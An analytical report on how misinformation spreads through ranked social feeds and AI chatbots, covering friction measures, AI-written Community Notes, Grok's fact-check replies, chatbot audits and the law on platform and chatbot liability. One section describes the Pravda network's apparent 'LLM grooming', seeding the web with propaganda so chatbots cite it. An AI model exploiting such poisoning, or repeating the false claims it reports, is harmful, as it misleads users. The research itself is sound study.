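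A uniform cut in sharing can still reduce the spread of false claims more than that of true ones. In the earlier example, each post or repost leads to 0.9 further reposts for a false claim and 0.8 for a true one, so the average cascade contains 10 posts for the false claim and 5 for the true one. If people share everything 20% less, these rates fall to 0.72 and 0.64. The false cascade shrinks by 64%, to about 3.6 posts, and the true one by 44%, to about 2.8. Friction reduces sharing at every step, so it has the largest effect on claims that would have spread furthest. The evidence on belief is less encouraging, since even removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on it.

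Accuracy prompts are meant to make people consider whether something is true before they share it. In an experiment published in 2021, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues sent Twitter users a message asking them to judge the accuracy of a single headline. Those users then shared links from somewhat more reliable sources. A year later, Pennycook and David Rand combined 20 survey experiments and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10%. People often share things without considering whether they believe them, so a prompt can work without changing anyone's beliefs. Prompts reduce exposure to misinformation only indirectly, when people share less of it with others.

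Platforms can withdraw advertising revenue from accounts that post falsehoods to make posting them less profitable. In October 2025, Science Feedback found signs that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels earned money from the platform, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%. Science Feedback concludes that the platforms' policies aren't working as intended. It didn't test what happens to exposure, sharing or belief when an account loses its revenue. Losing revenue might discourage people who post falsehoods for money, but it gives activists and people who believe their own posts little reason to stop.

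Outsiders can also test a new ranking without the platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did so on X during the 2024 US election campaign. About 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions. For ten days it moved these posts up or down their feeds. Seeing fewer of them made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect.

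The experiment changed what participants saw and how they felt, but it targeted hostile posts rather than false ones and didn't test belief in false claims. Researchers could use the same method to test a feed that demotes posts likely to be false. This would be harder, because a model can usually recognise an insult from the post alone but may need outside evidence to tell whether a claim is false.

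### Who decides what is credible, and who loses reach?

Demoting unreliable sources gives considerable power to whoever rates them. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the programme had led to "too much censorship". Professional fact-checkers strongly dispute this.

No ranking is neutral, which is a good reply to the claim that platforms would be neutral if they stopped judging credibility. For example, when Twitter gave replies 27 times the weight of likes, that also affected whose posts people saw. But this doesn't show that platforms, or the raters they choose, would judge credibility well.

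Li and Gao's gate avoids the problem by requiring no verdict on truth, but it also does not target false claims. Bridging spreads the decision among thousands of volunteers, who have their own biases. In their January study, Chuai and colleagues found that notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear than those on posts by right-leaning authors. Requiring agreement also gives each side something close to a veto, as in Los Angeles.

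In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, finds that notes could improve freedom of expression if they are fast, widespread and protected against manipulation. It also warns of risks in repressive countries and during crises. The Straits Times reports that the board doesn't consider notes an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

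Measures that reduce reach will also affect legitimate posts. For example, a flood warning may draw many reposts but few replies, so a reply threshold could delay it when people need it quickly. In Li and Gao's main test, the gate lowered the position of 53% of low-credibility posts but also 39% of high-credibility ones. They respond that high-credibility posts gained exposure as a group. This is a fair defence of the policy overall, but it doesn't help people who miss an urgent warning because the gate lowered its position.

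Demoting individual claims has a similar problem. Suppose 5% of posts are misleading, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag 40 misleading ones and 95 legitimate ones, so about 70% of the posts it demoted would be legitimate. This is a good reason to give such a classifier only a small influence on ranking. A legitimate post with a g of 0.5 would lose half its score at η = 1, but only about 10% at the η of 0.15 that Li and Gao tested. A misleading post with the same g would also lose only about 10%.

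## How do chatbots and feeds pass falsehoods to each other?

People can post a chatbot's false answer to a feed, and a chatbot can repeat a false post that it finds through search. The connection is more direct on X, where the platform's AI assistant, Grok, answers questions under posts and AI programs write many of the Community Notes. Researchers have measured several of these links separately, but there is much less evidence that falsehoods cycle between chatbots and feeds and multiply.

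### Machine-written falsehoods in feeds

Language models make false articles cheap to produce, whether the user means to deceive or just doesn't check the output. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) reports that NewsGuard's catalogue of websites publishing AI-written news with little human oversight grew from around 2,000 sites to more than 3,000 by March 2026. Sadeghi did this research at NewsGuard and now works for a company that sells protection against disinformation campaigns.

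The number of sites in the catalogue gives little idea of how much machine-written falsehood people see in their feeds, because a site can publish thousands of articles that hardly anyone sees, and some of those articles may be true.

Most evidence about reach is impressionistic. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports far more manipulated content, with far greater reach, in the war that began when a US–Israeli coalition attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 than in earlier conflicts. But manipulated content can include old footage with a false caption, which doesn't require AI.

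The questions people ask Grok provide indirect evidence. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to check posts on X, made between 1 January and 28 February 2026, the day that war began. About 90% of the requests that Grok answered concerned whether a claim was true, and 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic. The 5% may understate how much machine-made falsehood these users saw, because people don't question a fake that convinces them, and a false claim written by a machine would be counted in the 90%.

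### Chatbots that repeat what they find

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot they asked rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

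Many of the other answers were muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, the kind of baseline that studies of amplification need. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions, which limits what the test can show about everyday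 use.

NewsGuard's regular audits cover a wider range of news. Ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026, eleven chatbots did so more than 28% of the time, according to the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). A trend is hard to see in these numbers because the claims change with the news. The January audit used only ten claims, so a single claim repeated by every chatbot would have added ten percentage points to the rate.

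DW reports that chatbots are more likely to fail on new, fast-spreading stories and improve once they come across fact checks. But they don't always improve. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims in circulation, and the models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

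Some publishers may be writing for chatbots. Researchers have found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, uses 182 domains and publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots' output instead of persuading people directly. This tactic is now called LLM grooming.

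*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this explanation. On 22 April 2025, the researchers behind *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, four times each, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
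|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda on subjects that good sources barely cover, known as data voids. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

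The objection to NewsGuard's 33% is convincing, at least when the figure is used to estimate what ordinary users see. The argument against grooming as an explanation is weaker, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story. Lawfare describes false reports that Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky bought a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht with stolen aid. Reputable outlets had no reason to write about purchases that never happened, so at first a search for them would mostly find the propaganda. Several chatbots repeated the stories as fact.

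In the study, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The other 17 might reflect other websites, the models' training data or ordinary hallucination, which the researchers say they can't rule out. Testing the same models with search turned off would help show whether the claims had entered their training data.

Other studies find higher rates when they count more sources or choose harder questions. ISD asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages and found Russian state-attributed content, such as citations of state media, in 18% of responses. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views.

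In July 2026, the think tank Demos tested five models on lurid claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected them. Some of the models were small or old, and OpenAI has since retired its model, so current chatbots would probably do better.

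### Grok's answers under posts

Users of X often reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok usually answers within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. In the paper's sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time.

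Grok wasn't necessarily wrong about the rest, because the fact-checkers matched one another only 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its API matched the fact-checkers at about the same rate. Wack and Warren cite later figures from the same project, based on 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore seems to be about as good as a typical fact-checker at predicting what another fact-checker will decide. Because the fact-checkers disagree so much, it is hard to say how often they or Grok are right.

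Readers can't easily check Grok's answers, either. Only 30% of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Still, there is good evidence that answers like these can correct false beliefs. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading AI fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

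Grok also covers far more posts than Community Notes does. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4% had no note of any kind and only 3.3% displayed one, so Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note. Grok can also confirm that a post is true, while under X's rules only notes that call a post misleading can appear. This matters because people also doubt true posts. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the questioned posts accurate.

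A note appears on the post itself, but Grok's answer sits among the replies. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 169,137 exchanges which found that the answers often reach only small audiences. Asking Grok could even help a false post spread, because the question is itself a reply and X's formula favors posts that are predicted to get replies. This effect is inferred from the formula and remains conjecture until someone measures it.

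### Community Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review reports that eight AI accounts initially wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a single program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of these notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

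The program uses two versions of Grok to research a post and draft a note, and other models to reject drafts that human raters probably won't like. Those raters still decide which notes appear. AI writers have made notes much more common. The number that X displays each day rose by 86% in about a year, and 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June had no note from a human writer. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

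Miller and colleagues measured whether raters found the notes helpful, but did not test their accuracy. The program learns from past ratings, and one of its models selects posts on which a note is likely to succeed. It may therefore learn to avoid posts about which the two sides disagree, such as those about the Los Angeles vote-count rumour, where human volunteers already fail to get notes displayed. The program may also repeat a chatbot's errors. If Grok wrongly confirms a claim when a user asks about it, a note-writing program built on Grok may make the same mistake.

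Li and Bakker (2026) tested the quality of AI notes independently in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, with somewhat reassuring results. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters with moderate views scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially those on the right.

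Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. X showed their program a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and collected fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. But the program had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is worrying if such content becomes more common.

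Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objects that a project meant to involve the public now depends on a few bots and the people who run them. Raters can still reject notes, which partly addresses this objection, but they can only judge notes that people or bots have written.

### Could a language model rank posts by reliability?

The transformer in X's 2026 ranking system predicts reactions to posts, not whether they are true. It doesn't seem to change how the formula treats unreliable sources. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* repeated its simulation with a transformer and reached the same conclusion.

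A platform could ask a language model to rate each post's reliability and use the ratings to order the feed. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models gave claims fine-grained accuracy ratings. Using only what they had learned in training, they scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning and web search weren't enough to make them reliable, and evidence selected by people helped most. Ranking a feed could work with cruder ratings, and newer models may do better.

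If the ratings work because of selected evidence, then whoever selects it has much of the power over what people see. The choice of model also matters. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. Replacing one model with the other would reverse the treatment of about one in seven of these posts. The share would presumably be lower for posts in general, because people tend to ask about contested claims.

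Even accurate ratings would affect political groups unequally. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had in earlier studies. Republicans would therefore lose more reach, and many would see this as bias whether or not each rating was right.

Feeds could avoid relying on a model's verdict by demoting the posts that users question, but this would be a poor substitute because about half of those posts are accurate, if Grok's verdicts are roughly right.

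### What happens when remedies combine

Suppose language models write 50 false posts, each of which would get 1,000 views in a chronological feed. If the feed's ranking multiplies those views by 1.5, the posts get 75,000 views in total. Halving the number of false posts would reduce the total to 37,500, removing the amplification would reduce it to 50,000, and doing both would reduce it to 25,000.

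Halving the posts prevents 37,500 views and removing the amplification prevents 25,000. Doing both prevents 50,000, not 62,500, because the two remedies prevent some of the same views.

The example's main omission is that people write much of the misinformation in feeds. If models write only 10 of the 50 posts, making models more accurate achieves far less:

| | Models write all 50 posts | Models write 10 of the 50 |
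|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Halve the models' false posts | 37,500 | 67,500 |
| Remove amplification | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both | 25,000 | 45,000 |

In the second case, changing the feed has more than three times the effect of halving the models' errors. More accurate models would also still write false posts for people who deliberately ask for them, unless the models refuse.

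The example assumes that every post reaches the same number of people, but one viral falsehood can reach more than hundreds of obscure ones combined. It also assumes that ranking amplifies every false post, although X's ranked feed showed people fewer links to unreliable sites in 2022. It counts views, which may not change what anyone believes.

### Is there a self-reinforcing loop?

Chatbots evidently draw on AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four AI search tools 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classed about 16% of the sources the tools cited as AI-written. The most worrying possibility is a loop in which chatbots repeat falsehoods from the web, people publish the answers, and chatbots then find those too. Parts of this loop do happen, but the study didn't trace any falsehood all the way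 through it, and AI-written text isn't necessarily false.

A loop sustains itself only if each false page leads, on average, to at least one new one. Suppose a false story starts on 50 pages and 1,000 people ask chatbots about it. If the chatbots repeat it to a quarter of them, and 1% of those people publish what they were told, the result is two or three new pages. That is about 5% of the original number, so the loop would soon die out.

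If 100,000 people ask, the same rates give 250 new pages, and the story grows. However, a story that popular is likely to attract fact-checkers, whose work should make chatbots less likely to repeat it. The loop therefore seems most plausible for stories that many people ask about before anyone has checked them. The audits estimate how often chatbots repeat a false story when asked, but not the other rates in this calculation, such as how often people publish the answers.

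Search tools can also cite better sources than their users would otherwise see. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the websites cited in Google's AI summaries averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the other results on the first page. The comparison leaves out sites without a credibility rating, which may include many new or obscure ones.

False text could also return as training data, which would affect models even when they don't search the web. Frequent word patterns strongly influence what a model learns, so publishing a claim many times might teach it to models. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles a year would be a tiny share of a training set of billions of documents, but they could be most of the text on a story that few others cover.

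The best evidence that this can happen on a large scale is a *Nature* study that NPR describes. Models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. These results concern tone more than false claims, and they reflect a state's influence over a whole country's media, an influence that a network of obscure websites doesn't have.

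Developers can break this part of the loop by filtering training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training text. Accurate text can also accumulate, as false text does. Wack and other researchers found that models may get much better at answering questions about false stories when fact-checking articles enter their training data.

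## What do laws and courts require of chatbot makers and platforms?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on showing people false posts. EU law requires the largest platforms to explain how they rank posts, assess the risks of that ranking and offer an alternative, while US law makes such duties hard to impose. Companies have less legal protection when their own chatbots produce a falsehood, though courts disagree about how much protection remains.

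### What the Digital Services Act asks of feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest platforms to state in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. Platforms don't have to publish code or exact weights. X's users in 2023 could have learned from such a statement that predicted replies counted for more than predicted likes, but not that they counted 27 times as much.

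The DSA places further duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, public debate and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. The DSA doesn't make misinformation illegal, but a platform that finds its ranking spreads false voting information must respond, and it can choose which measures to take.

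These platforms must also offer a version of each feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular posts would qualify, although EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes this as a duty to offer a chronological feed. A list of the most popular posts could show a false post to more people than the engagement feed does.

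Finally, the platforms must give researchers access to public data and, since October 2025, let approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks.

### Enforcement so far

The clearest court ruling on feeds comes from Amsterdam, where the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the apps switched back to the ranked feed when reopened. In October 2025, a judge ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a Dutch user had chosen it. The judge reasoned that users don't have a real choice if the app keeps undoing it. The ruling was preliminary, and Meta said it would appeal.

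The Commission issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, to X in December 2025. The fine concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertising records and its barriers to researchers, not its recommender. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the remedies X proposed, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The Commission extended a separate investigation to X's recommender in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have reached a decision by early December 2026.

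Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election. EDRi reports that the court found one candidate had received disproportionate online exposure, amplified by algorithms. The European Commission then opened an investigation into whether TikTok had failed to reduce risks to elections. That investigation was still open in February 2026.

The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender come from a separate investigation that it opened in February 2024, before the election. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026) concerns repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A July finding against Facebook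 and Instagram also concerned addictive design, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), but none of these findings is about false content.

The duty to assess risks also has a weakness, because each platform writes its own assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X has published three annual reports without assessing Grok, although the chatbot is built into the platform. X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok users then generated at least 23,000 such images in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against disinformation if they can't enforce the law on plainly illegal material.

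### Why the United States has no equivalent

Section 230, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory claim on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Meta.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether this protection covers the decision to recommend a post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one court held that it does, because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. That case concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge".

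Repealing Section 230 wouldn't make platforms liable for most misinformation, because most of it is lawful. A false claim that a vaccine is dangerous usually doesn't defame anyone, and the First Amendment's protection of speech has no general exception for falsehoods.

The First Amendment also limits what legislators can require platforms to do with their feeds and what they can require them to disclose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, though it left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The same year, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as misinformation, finding that those parts probably compelled companies to speak about controversial subjects.

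### Is an AI search summary the company's own statement?

Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), decided in May that it is. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious firms it had no connection with. The first source cited in the overview did not mention the publisher.

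Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German law generally requires a search engine to act on a result only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court gave several reasons for treating the overview differently:

- The AI had organised the material in its own words and had made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.
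- People need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
- The publisher couldn't sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made, so without Google's liability it might have no remedy.

The court therefore refused Google the protection that the DSA gives to companies hosting other people's content. It prohibited the false statements and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

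A court in Aachen followed this reasoning in September. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes longer answers, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Google declined to act on the doctor's two complaints. The court noted that Google would have learned the claims were false if it had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI.

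But a Berlin court took a different view on 1 June, a few days after the Munich judgment. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, so the two decisions don't directly contradict each other. Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that the Munich one could encourage companies to restrict too much.

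The disagreement matters most when a summary faithfully repeats a false page. The Munich court put most weight on claims that appeared in none of the sources, but its point about the AI's own words and structure could also cover faithful summaries. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots with search often report the wrong page accurately. It is unclear whether a company would be liable for such an error if it were defamatory.

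### Do warnings protect the maker?

They helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and given it a link. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

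The court rejected Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI for three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Third, he had suffered no harm, since Riehl never published the accusation.

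The decision therefore doesn't establish that a warning is enough on its own. A private person who was fired because their employer believed a similar answer would have a much stronger case.

In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people are normally responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. The overviews in that case contained no notice that they might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide what a prominent warning would change.

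Walters sought damages, which required proof of fault, while the Munich publisher sought an order to stop, which did not require it under German law. A company can more easily accept an order to remove one false statement than a rule that makes it pay for every error.

### Data protection and consumer law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. It has no exception for systems that carry a warning. But it protects only individuals, so the Munich publisher couldn't use it.

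The rule that personal data must be accurate is easier to apply to a database, where someone can edit an entry, than to a language model, which generates its answers from probabilities spread across its parameters. In 2024, the campaign group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but not correct the date. The group later filed a complaint for a Norwegian man after ChatGPT made up a story that he had murdered his children. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) includes the false story among its examples.

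Li and colleagues argue that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. The more often a chatbot is right, the more people trust it, and the less likely they are to notice its remaining errors. This is a good argument for also requiring chatbots to express uncertainty, but not for tolerating more errors about people.

Businesses can also be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, but the airline's rules required him to apply beforehand. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The correct rule was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one page over another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that doesn't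 depend on special consumer legislation.

Consumer law applies more directly to advertised accuracy claims. Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patient records to hospitals, advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. This disclosure is useful even when the advertised number is correct, because a hallucination rate can change severalfold depending on the denominator.

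### Ordering speech and producing it

Suppose someone posts on X that a named doctor has a criminal conviction, and Grok wrongly confirms it in a reply. In Germany, X would generally have to act on the post only after learning of it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, though, Grok's reply would be the company's own statement from the start. In the United States, Section 230 would normally protect X from a lawsuit over the post. It probably wouldn't protect the reply, because no other person provided it, but the doctor would still have to prove fault. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in its defense against Walters.

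This distinction makes sense for deciding who should pay for a defamatory sentence, because a post has a human author whom the victim can sue. It is less helpful for amplification. If the original post reaches a million people and Grok's reply reaches fifty, X's ranking may have done far more damage than its chatbot. The DSA's risk duties are meant to address this kind of harm, but they give the doctor no simple claim for compensation.

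### Have the rules reduced either effect?

There is no good evidence that laws have reduced misinformation on platforms. Science Feedback's estimate of the share of false or misleading posts on TikTok rose during 2025, when the EU's Digital Services Act was fully in force. This doesn't show that the law failed, since the share might have risen further without it.

In *Scrolling towards the ballot box*, a review for the Dutch parliament, Ex, van Eeden and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing measures against foreign interference through recommender systems are only partially effective. They also find that researchers depend on the platforms' cooperation, which makes it hard to tell whether the measures work. Better data access could therefore be among the DSA's most useful effects, even if it doesn't directly reduce exposure to misinformation. The right to a feed without profiling may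 help less, since Meta's chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked ones in 2020.

The law's clearest effects on chatbots are on individual statements. By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overview distinguished the publisher from the dubious firm, although Google attributed the change to machine learning. The number of new court cases about invented citations fell during 2026, but Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. No study has compared hallucination rates in countries with stricter and looser liability, and the comparison would be difficult because companies usually offer the same models in both.

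### The free-speech objection

Critics argue that these rules lead companies to suppress lawful speech, because a platform that faces a fine of 6% of its turnover for a vaguely defined risk may remove anything controversial. The US government has called the EU's enforcement censorship, and the dispute has led to tariff threats, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*.

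The objection is weak against duties to disclose ranking criteria, share data with researchers and offer another feed, because none of these requires anyone to decide what is true. It is stronger against the duty to reduce risks to public debate, since a regulator could use that duty to press platforms to remove opinions it dislikes. The usual reply is that the DSA regulates systems, not individual posts, and requires platforms to consider freedom of expression. Whether that is enough will depend on what the Commission demands in a case about political content, and it has not yet decided one.

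Liability for chatbots' false statements could also suppress true ones. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off answers that contained certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. If a chatbot gave 1,000 answers about people, 950 of them right and 50 defamatory, blocking every name would prevent the 50 defamatory answers but also the 950 right ones. A duty to correct errors after a complaint would preserve the right answers, but if only ten victims found out and complained, 40 defamatory answers would remain.

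The German orders are closer to the second approach. They prohibit specific statements about specific people or companies, and in both cases Google had received a complaint first. The Munich court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after such a complaint, but left the question open.
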